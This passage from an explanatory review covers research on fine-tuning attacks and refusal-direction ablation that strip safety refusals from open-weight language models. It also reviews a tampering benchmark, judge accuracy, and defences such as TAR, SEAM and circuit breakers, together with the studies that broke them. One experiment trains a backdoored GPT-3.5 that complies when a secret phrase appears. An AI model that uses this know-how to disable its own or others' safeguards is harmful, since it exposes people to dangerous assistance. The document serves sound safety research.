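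The effect spread well beyond the training examples. The 200 questions came from three categories of harm that the training had left out. Training was also only in English, but the attacked Llama-2-13B answered 98.5 percent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French, compared with about 19 percent in each language before the attack. The training probably reduced the model's general tendency to refuse, which let it use information it had already learned, since a hundred examples could hardly have taught it how to answer all these questions.

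Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards unintentionally. After they fine-tuned the models on a widely used collection of ordinary instructions, the share of harmful responses rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Mixing refusals into the ordinary instructions lowered GPT-3.5's rate to 19.7 percent at best, still well above the original 5.5 percent.

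A company that tests a model after fine-tuning may not notice the damage to its safeguards. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of the requests without the phrase and 63.3 percent with it.

These attacks have since become common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

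### Why so little training is enough

Attackers can undo a model's refusal training with far less data than developers used for it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer the leading explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, where they argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to their 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

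Those openings account for much of the effect of safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers wrote a short refusal at the start of each reply and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording. In the text used to train a base model, people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, and the model continues the reply accordingly. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

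The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose these two factors are 0.5 and 0.6 in the base model, so that the harmful reply has a probability of 0.30. Safety training can cut this to 0.003 by lowering the first factor to 0.005 and leaving the second alone. Ordinary tests would then rarely produce the harmful reply, but if something restored the opening, the rest would still follow with a probability of 0.6. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved roughly this way. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time.

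Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening its reply with a refusal. People who write example replies don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow one.

If the account is right, it also explains why fine-tuning attacks work so quickly. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training example has probability $p$, its loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient pushes its score up with a strength of $1 - p$. A harmful opening token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 and gets a push of 0.999, while a later token with a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 and gets a push of 0.2. Training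 therefore concentrates on the opening, which is where the safeguard would be on this account.

When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 22.4 percent after two optimiser steps, to 76.4 percent after four and to 87.9 percent after six.

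They suggest that harmless fine-tuning does damage for a similar reason. Aligned models also learn stock openings for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the responses in many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large changes at the first tokens, which may disrupt refusals as well. When they trained the model to summarise conversations, the attack success rate reached 22.1 percent in the first ten steps and only 25.5 percent after more than 600.

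### How far this explanation goes

To test the account, Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training loss to keep the model's probabilities for the first five tokens close to their original values. They also started the optimiser with smaller steps. The attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 1.5 percent before fine-tuning. The table shows the rate after fine-tuning with each measure alone and with both.

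| Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Smaller first steps only | Protected opening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The first row supports the account, because protecting the five opening tokens prevented most of the damage from harmful examples. The second row fits it less well, because the same protection made almost no difference when the model learned to summarise conversations, while smaller first steps prevented nearly all the damage. For at least some harmless training, the size of the first steps seems to matter more than which tokens they affect. Neither measure would stop an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can train without them.

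A second experiment fits this account less well. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to break off and refuse partway through harmful replies, to extend the effect of safety training to later tokens. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful reply then succeeded only 2.8 percent of the time, down from 42.1 percent. Fine-tuning the model to summarise conversations also did little damage, with an attack success rate of 2.1 percent. But fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for the original model. If shallow training were the whole reason for the weakness, deeper training should have helped more. The experiment isn't decisive, because the researchers added the deeper refusals to a finished model using only 256 harmful requests, rather than training one that way from the start.

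Newer work suggests that the depth of a model's refusals depends on how developers train it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of a reply, but this doesn't establish that they would resist fine-tuning. In the experiment on Llama-2, deeper refusals protected far better against supplied openings than against harmful fine-tuning.

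Even if safety training mainly changes the first words of a model's output, the model may still detect harm internally well beyond them without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at later points in a reply and examined the activations there. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly these activations separated it from a harmless one.

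### A benchmark of 21 models and nine attacks

The early studies used different models, judges and training settings, so their results are hard to compare. A model could also look resistant only because the attack was weak. Hossain and colleagues tried to solve both problems by running the same nine attacks on every model and searching for the best settings each time.

| Family | Number of attacks | What the attacker does |
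|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | 2 | Trains on ordinary text, to represent accidental damage |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 2 | Trains on harmful requests with compliant replies |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 1 | Does the same in a language other than English |
| Jailbreak-tuning | 3 | Trains on harmful examples that include a jailbreak, so the model learns to give in to it |
| Embedding attack | 1 | Leaves the weights alone and adjusts extra vectors that enter the model with the prompt |

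Harmless and harmful fine-tuning each come in a full and a low-rank version. For the eight attacks that involve training, a program used the results of earlier attempts to choose promising settings for later ones. Each attack was tried 40 times on each model, for a total of 6,720 attempts. The scores below are the highest among attempts that stayed within the benchmark's limit of a one-tenth loss in general ability.

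In the worst case, all 21 models had harmfulness scores above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B whose added defences failed. The set also includes base models, but their high scores are little evidence of how durable safeguards are, since these models had no safety training to lose. The instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B is similarly weak evidence because its harmfulness score was already high before tampering.

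Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a more informative test because it did have substantial safety training. After malicious fine-tuning, it refused only 10 percent of harmful requests, averaged across the attacks. The judge rated its other replies about 4.8 out of 5 on average for both specificity and convincingness.

Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe attack. It was also the most severe in an earlier version of the paper, where harmful examples made up only a small part of its training data. In that version, multilingual fine-tuning was about as damaging as direct harmful fine-tuning. Low-rank harmful fine-tuning needed less computing than full harmful fine-tuning and was at least as effective on 14 of the 21 models.

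Harmless fine-tuning also tended to make models more harmful, but less so than malicious attacks. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 0.34 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.74 after the malicious attacks in the earlier version. The embedding attack was also comparatively mild on models with seven or eight billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker because each run took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack, and the researchers used one fixed configuration instead of searching for a better one.

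### Whether size or post-training helps

The 21 models have at most about eight billion parameters, and Hossain and colleagues also tested models with 32 and 70 billion. Among the 21, small models sometimes looked more resistant than they were. The base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version with eight billion. The small model scored lower mostly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Refusals explain little of the gap, since the small model refused 12 percent of requests and the large one 10 percent.

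Post-training had opposite effects in two model families. The table shows average scores after the malicious attacks, assigned by an automatic judge trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
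| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

At eight billion parameters, the two Llama versions refused equally often after tampering, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Learning to follow instructions apparently made it more useful to an attacker once the refusals were gone. In Qwen3, post-training had an advantage partly because the post-trained models refused more often and partly because they gave poorer answers. At eight billion parameters, the advantage came mainly from the poorer answers. These results give little reason to think that ordinary post-training makes refusals durable.

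### What the benchmark leaves out

The worst-case scores depend on how hard the researchers searched. Choosing the best of 40 attempts with the same test that produces the final score overstates that score slightly, but a real attacker could search longer or accept more damage to the model. When Hossain and colleagues let models lose a fifth of their MMLU-Pro score instead of a tenth, harmfulness rose further. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger set of harmful examples raised the best low-rank results from about 0.63 to about 0.7, while other optimisers brought no improvement.

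A worst-case score also doesn't measure how much effort the attack took. Two models could both score 0.8, even if one got there after a few fine-tuning steps and the other only near the end of the longest run. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single number, the tamper resistance integral. A safeguard that only slows an attacker down may still be worth having for an open-weight developer, and a benchmark that reports only the most damaging result can miss that benefit.

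The larger gap is that none of the nine attacks deletes the refusal direction. The paper's background section lists this among the kinds of attack its toolkit implements, but the reported experiments don't include it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful training alone is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because users can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources. It tests refusal ablation separately. The omission hardly changes the conclusion about undefended models, because fine-tuning had already removed their safeguards. It matters more for a model trained to withstand fine-tuning, which could resist all nine attacks and still stop refusing when one direction is deleted.

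## What a model can do once it no longer refuses

Fine-tuning a model or deleting its refusal direction can make it comply with harmful requests, but the resulting danger depends on how useful its answers are. Refusals can hide a model's lack of ability, so researchers remove them and check the quality of its answers.

### Compliance and competence

Computer security suits this kind of test because researchers can often check whether code works, and defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three small Qwen2.5 models 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for misuse. Deleting the refusal direction raised the average score on the defensive tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised the share of misuse requests that drew an unsafe answer from 10% to 47%.

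The edited models became more compliant but not much better at security work. The original models refused only 17 percent of the defensive tasks, so most of their lost marks came from poor answers. The edit was also weak, since it deleted the direction at a single layer and lowered the refusal rate on these tasks only to 11 percent. Deleting a random direction lowered refusals by the same amount and gave a score of 0.47, so even the small gain may have little to do with the refusal direction. The misuse figures come from ten requests to each of three models, and unsafe answers rose from 3 to 14 out of 30.

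Fine-tuning the models on security tasks raised their score to 0.87, with an unsafe share of 0.13. Unlike deleting a direction, this training could teach the models how to do the work. The gain was smaller on four repair tasks that David and Gervais checked by running the code, where the original models solved a quarter and the fine-tuned models solved half.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated willingness from ability more clearly. They asked three Qwen coding models to add a common database flaw to safe programs. The altered programs could be used to train software that detects such flaws. Three automatic checkers examined the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the checkers flagged. Deleting refusal directions cut refusals to between 0 and 2 percent in all three models.

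| Model and test programs | Refused before editing | Succeeded before editing | Succeeded after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, longer programs | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B, short programs | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7B, longer programs | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B, short programs | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14B, longer programs | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B, short programs | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The largest model could do the task before editing, but its refusals made it look incapable. The smallest model rarely refused, and editing didn't improve its performance. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. Before editing, the middle model attempted about 27 percent of the longer programs and succeeded on about 81 percent of those attempts, so its 90 percent success rate after editing is close to what would be expected from its existing skill.

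Carleo and colleagues accepted an edited model only if it still wrote sound code, and otherwise adjusted the edit and tried again. Their results therefore show that careful editing can preserve this skill, but not that every edit does. A model with seven billion parameters could also do the task, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large a model must be to have harder skills.

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested models on harder tasks that required inspecting files, running tools and gathering evidence over many steps. They compared four models with less restricted versions published by other people. Each version attempted 30 tasks five times. The less restricted Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0 percent of its runs and the original in 0.7 percent, or about 21 runs and one run out of 150. A smaller Gemma pair showed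 a similar gap. But the less restricted Qwen model succeeded less often than its original, in 2.0 percent of runs compared with 5.3 percent, and the less restricted Llama model could not use the tools reliably.

Neither version of the 31B model openly refused any task, so refusals don't explain the Gemma result. The less restricted versions also did better at ordinary programming, which suggests that the modifications changed something besides refusal. No version of any model solved the hardest tasks, which required showing that a flaw could be triggered or that a repair had worked.

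### Side effects of removing refusals

How much ability a model loses along with its refusals depends on the method used to remove them. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed refusals from six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, once by fine-tuning and once by deleting the refusal direction from the weights. Fine-tuning removed more refusals on three of the models, and deleting the direction removed more on the other three.

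The two methods' side effects differed much more. Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 13.4 percent and weight editing by 2.2 percent. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning but was 80.3 after weight editing. Fine-tuning also made the models hallucinate more, stating things that were false or that their source didn't support. The share of summaries that contradicted or went beyond the original dialogue rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by 1.7 points after weight editing.

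This damage affected how useful the models were for attacks. Halloran had each model write prompts to get past the refusals of two other models, which gave 12 comparisons with the originals. The weight-edited models did better than the originals in all 12, while the fine-tuned ones did worse in six. But in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, weight editing lowered the refusal rate only from 81.2 to 70.6 percent and reduced general ability more than fine-tuning did.

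The comparison probably overstates how much fine-tuning reduces a model's ability. Halloran's training data was mostly ordinary text with a few harmful examples mixed in, a mix that other researchers had used to get past the checks on a closed model's fine-tuning service. Someone who has the weights doesn't face those checks. In *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuning on 100 examples removed nearly all refusals and lowered no model's average ability score by more than a point.

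However, standard ability tests can miss some of the damage. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski and colleagues had an automatic judge rate Llama 3 models' answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered these ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Deleting the refusal direction left the ratings almost unchanged. The loss from fine-tuning was smaller in larger models, so it may be a minor obstacle for someone attacking a large model.

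### Attacks that succeed only on paper

An attack can get a high harmfulness score on StrongREJECT while destroying the model's knowledge, because StrongREJECT doesn't test whether the instructions in a reply would work. A search for the highest score can therefore settle on such an attack, as long as the model's replies still read well. This happened in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, where Qwen3-8B looked harmful even though its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent.

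Some automated searches for edits limit how far an edit may shift the model's probabilities for the first token of its replies to harmless requests. This check takes less compute than testing the model's abilities directly, but it can miss damage because a reply can begin normally and go wrong later. Young found that a small shift didn't guarantee that the model had kept its abilities.

Even a full test of general ability leaves out the questions the model used to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues, whom Young cites, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects, where researchers can safely check the answers. Jailbreak prompts then got the models to answer, but with accuracy up to 92 percent lower. The experiment bypassed refusals with prompts rather than by editing the model, so deleting a direction may affect accuracy quite differently.

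### How often judges are wrong

A judge has to decide whether a model answered a request before assessing whether the answer is correct. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, collected 7,040 human labels for replies to unsafe requests and compared automatic judges' decisions with those labels. A reply counted as help only if it contained substantial content that served the request, regardless of any warnings or promises that came with it.

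They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. People labelled 69.6 percent of the replies as refusals, so a judge that called every reply a refusal would agree with them 69.6 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0.

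The table adds a rough error rate for each judge, calculated by assuming that the judge labels replies as refusals about as often as people do.

| Judge | Kappa | Approximate share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | 27% |
| WildGuard, a model trained for safety moderation | 0.61 | 17% |
| GPT-4o with a written instruction | 0.79 | 9% |
| Language models fine-tuned as judges | 0.81 to 0.84 | 7 to 8% |

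The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they were trained on 2,640 of the human labels, and so on the same definition of a refusal. They might do worse on other data. Safety training can also make a model a worse judge. When Xie and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B to reason step by step before deciding, its kappa was −0.51, because it often refused to give a judgement when the request was unsafe.

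If a damaged model produces nonsense, a keyword search counts the reply as compliance because it finds no refusal. Under the definition in *SORRY-Bench*, the same reply counts as a refusal because it doesn't help the user.

These errors affect comparisons between edited models. In Young's tests, keyword counts and WildGuard gave about the same average refusal rate, but they differed by an average of seven percentage points on individual models. Keyword matching can miss a refusal in unusual words and can also mistake a warning followed by an answer for a refusal. These errors may cancel out across many models but not within any one model. A second automatic judge agreed with WildGuard fairly well on the edited models (kappa 0.82), but both could make the same mistakes. Young had no human labels for the edited models' replies, so the error rate on those replies is unknown.

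### Whether larger models escape these limits

Most of the models that failed at security tasks were small, and open-weight models are becoming more capable. The evidence mostly supports critics who argue that the incompetence of a model stripped of its refusals protects people only until someone releases a better one.

Removing a model's safeguards raises its estimated dangerous capabilities, an increase that *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski and colleagues, calls the safety gap. The gap grew with model size in both the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In Llama 3, accuracy on questions relevant to biological weapons rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest. These raw scores understate the relative difference, because each question has four options and guessing alone would give 25 percent. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest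 model scores about 40 percent and the largest about 80 percent.

With the safeguards in place, the estimate stayed roughly constant across model sizes, so a developer who tested only those versions would have missed almost all of the increase. The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, so the estimate would be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately. It also measures knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

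*Cleave* (2026) reports that after guardrails were removed, models' ability to exploit security flaws rose steadily with the capability of the original model. This fits the results of Carleo and colleagues, in which larger models refused more before editing and succeeded more often afterwards.

Refusals aren't much harder to remove from larger models. The strongest attack of one type that Hossain and colleagues found gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a harmfulness score of 0.93, and the eight-billion-parameter version 0.83. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) deleted a refusal direction from 24 models with 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters. The number of refusals that disappeared varied by model but didn't depend on size, and no model lost more than 2.8 points on MMLU.

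The largest of these models, Kimi K2, went from refusing every cybersecurity request in the researchers' own test set to refusing 7 percent. On requests from public benchmarks, its refusal rate fell only from 88 to 51 percent. The results show that a trillion-parameter model can lose many of its refusals and keep its general knowledge. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for a security company that wants such models for authorised testing, counted refusals by matching phrases, so they did not measure how useful the new answers are.

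By August 2025, open-weight models had also nearly matched closed ones on at least one sensitive test. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The best models on that test, some open-weight, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

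The failures of small models are therefore a poor guide to what someone could do with the best current open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do. They would also set a lower capability threshold for treating an open-weight model as dangerous than for a closed one, because tests before release may miss capabilities that later fine-tuning can bring out.

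## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps of harmful fine-tuning, so researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards meant to survive it. But as Hossain and colleagues point out, each group tends to test its own method with its own attacks and measures. Comparing these safeguards requires defining what a safeguard has to withstand.

### A definition of tamper resistance

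Let $\theta$ be the weights that a developer releases and $a(\theta)$ the weights after an attack $a$. Let $H$ measure how harmful a model's replies are, $U$ its general ability, and $c(a)$ the cost of the attack, for example in training steps. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(a(\theta)) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(a) \le B, \quad U(a(\theta)) \ge f\,U(\theta)$$

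The attacker may use any attack in the set $\mathcal{A}$ that stays within the budget $B$ and preserves at least a fraction $f$ of the model's ability. The safeguard holds if harmfulness stays at or below the limit $\varepsilon$ under every such attack. In the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, $f$ is 0.9.

The verdict depends on all of these choices. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and four attacks on a model would have the following effects.

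| Attack | Cost in steps | Ability kept | Harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short full fine-tuning | 100 | 98% | 0.10 |
| Long full fine-tuning | 1,000 | 95% | 0.60 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 100 | 97% | 0.45 |
| Aggressive full fine-tuning | 100 | 70% | 0.80 |

A tester who considers only full fine-tuning, with a budget of 500 steps and a floor of 90 percent, would call the model resistant, because only the first attack qualifies. If the tester raises the budget to 1,000 steps, the second attack also qualifies, and the model fails. The model also fails if the tester allows low-rank fine-tuning or lowers the floor to 60 percent.

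Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting the weights with noise would satisfy the formula, so the defended model must also stay about as capable as the original. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

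Nobody can test every possible attack, so the worst result in a test is only a lower bound on how badly a safeguard can fail. A stronger attack can later defeat a safeguard that passed.

### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues built a defence called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats four steps:

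1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how far the attack has weakened the copy's safeguard.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same kind of attack would do less damage.
4. Adjust them as well to preserve the model's predictions and activations on harmless text.

The objective combines the last two steps:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

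The first term is the average loss after a simulated attack, and the second penalises damage to ordinary abilities. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

TAR treats an attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because it may not be feasible to calculate exactly how changing the starting weights would affect the end of a 64-step attack. Suppose a simulated attack moves one weight from 1.0 to 0.7, and the model would be safer at 0.8. TAR then raises the original weight to 1.1, assuming the next attack will again lower it by 0.3. The approximation is poor if the attack takes a different path from the new starting point.

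The choice of loss also mattered. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make it spike for the first few steps, after which the attack quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, it worked better to train the attacked copy to spread its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens. For refusals, they trained the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful reply.

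Booster, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates a single harmful step instead of 64. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals*, explain its update. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, Booster takes a small step to the weights

$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h \rVert}$$

and computes the harmful gradient again there, giving $\tilde g_h$. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using

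$$g = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h)$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient from ordinary refusal training. The term in brackets approximates the gradient of $L_h(\theta) - L_h(\tilde\theta)$, the amount by which one harmful step lowers the harmful loss $L_h$. If a step would cut that loss from 5.0 to 4.0, Booster looks for nearby weights where the same step would cut it only to, say, 4.8. This slows the attacker's first step, but the update contains nothing about the hundredth.

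### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that making harmful fine-tuning harder does not solve the underlying problem, because the gradient still moves the model towards harmful behaviour. Their method, SEAM, trains the model so that following this gradient makes it useless.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_a$, which changes the harmless loss by approximately

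$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the harmless loss. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimize the cosine similarity between $g_a$ and $g_b$. For example, if $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the cosine similarity is −0.8. A step of 0.1 against $g_a$ lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.08.

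A few such steps might not do enough damage, so SEAM also raises the model's loss on harmful replies, which forces the attacker to take more steps. It raises the logarithm of that loss, whose gradient is $\nabla L / L$, so the push weakens as the loss grows. This helps keep the training from destroying the model. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Computing how a weight change affects the angle between two gradients would normally require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so SEAM estimates the effect by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

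Wang, Zhu and Wang report that weak attacks on SEAM models achieved little, while strong ones made the models collapse. The defence succeeds against strong attacks only because the definition sets a minimum level of ability. Without that minimum, these attacks might count as successful, because a collapsed model might still produce text that a judge rates as harmful.

The guarantee from the gradients is also local because they change as the weights move, so opposition at the released weights may not last through a long attack. Even at the released weights, some direction lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the example, a step of length 0.1 against $g_a + g_b$ lowers each loss by about 0.03. Harmful learning along that path is slower but doesn't damage the model.

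### Disrupting harmful internal states

Other defences change the activations that harmful text produces. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove information about harmful text from a model's layers, so that fine-tuning would have little to build on. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three parts of this training. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, another preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and the third pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer.

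Rosati and colleagues apply the noise only to the harmful reply, not the request. The same request also appears in the training data with a safe reply, so applying noise to it would have pushed its activations in contradictory directions. They also found that the number of training examples greatly affected the defence's strength.

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, train the model so that its activations for harmful inputs are at right angles to the original model's. If an activation was $(3, 4)$, training might move it to $(4, -3)$, which is at right angles because $3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3) = 0$. The later layers then don't receive the pattern they would have used to produce a harmful reply. Circuit breakers work well against jailbreak prompts, where the attacker can't change the weights, but someone who can train the model may be able to move the activations back.

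Tamirisa and colleagues compared several of these methods after five fine-tuning attacks. The table shows the average attack success rate and a pre-attack conversation score out of 10.

| Safeguard | Original model | Conversation score | Attack success rate after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| Representation noising | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 74.5% |
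| TAR | Llama-3-8B | 6.3 | 63.9% |

TAR did best, but the attacks still succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time, and the model lost 1.8 points of conversational ability. Representation noising is harder to judge here because it started from a different model.

TAR looked much stronger at withholding dangerous knowledge. An undefended Llama-3-8B answered 70.5 percent of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. TAR reduced this to 28.1 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and accuracy averaged 35.2 percent after 26 fine-tuning attacks. The attacks raised accuracy from 31.2 to 64.9 percent when the model was defended with an earlier method for removing knowledge. TAR also lowered accuracy on questions about other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

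### The durability study of 2024

These results did not hold up for long. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), released by researchers at Princeton and Google in December 2024, studied TAR's biosecurity model and the published representation-noising model. It mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed their safeguards could withstand, with small details changed.

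Repeating the attacks was enough to break both defences. The original test of representation noising used a fixed order for the training examples. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the developers' results fell within the range of the new results. But in two of the three training settings, the most harmful run was about as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third partly succeeded. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each brought accuracy above 60 percent.

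An attacker can keep the best run and discard the others. If a single run succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, this is 83 percent. A defence that stops most individual runs can therefore offer little protection against someone who tries five times.

Averaging over different attacks hides failures in the same way. The version of the TAR paper that Qi, Wei and colleagues examined reported the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. If 27 attacks left harmfulness at 0.05 and one raised it to 0.90, the mean would be only 0.08, but an attacker would use the attack that worked. TAR's developers had found that low-rank fine-tuning largely broke the safeguard, though they did not stress this in their headline claims.

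Qi, Wei and colleagues also examined why TAR stopped some attacks. The gradients became enormous at the start of fine-tuning, and the resulting weight changes probably wrecked the model. An attack with a more stable start avoided this and consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's developers had chosen their loss function because it seemed to hinder the attacker throughout training, but at least part of the protection came from the first few steps.

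Much of the harmful information also remained in the models. Fine-tuning the representation-noising model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Training TAR's model on biology text covering knowledge that its developers had meant to preserve largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Neither dataset contained the restored information, so it must have already been in the models. In an early version of TAR's model, presenting the questions in the usual chat format raised accuracy from about 25 to over 45 percent without any training. A later version fixed this, but became oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

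An earlier version of the TAR paper reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version refers to hundreds.

### Defended models in a common benchmark

Hossain and colleagues ran the same search for the strongest attack on defended models as on undefended ones. They first tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' developers had published. Only TAR clearly reduced the worst-case harmfulness score, from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that loss, 0.08 came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

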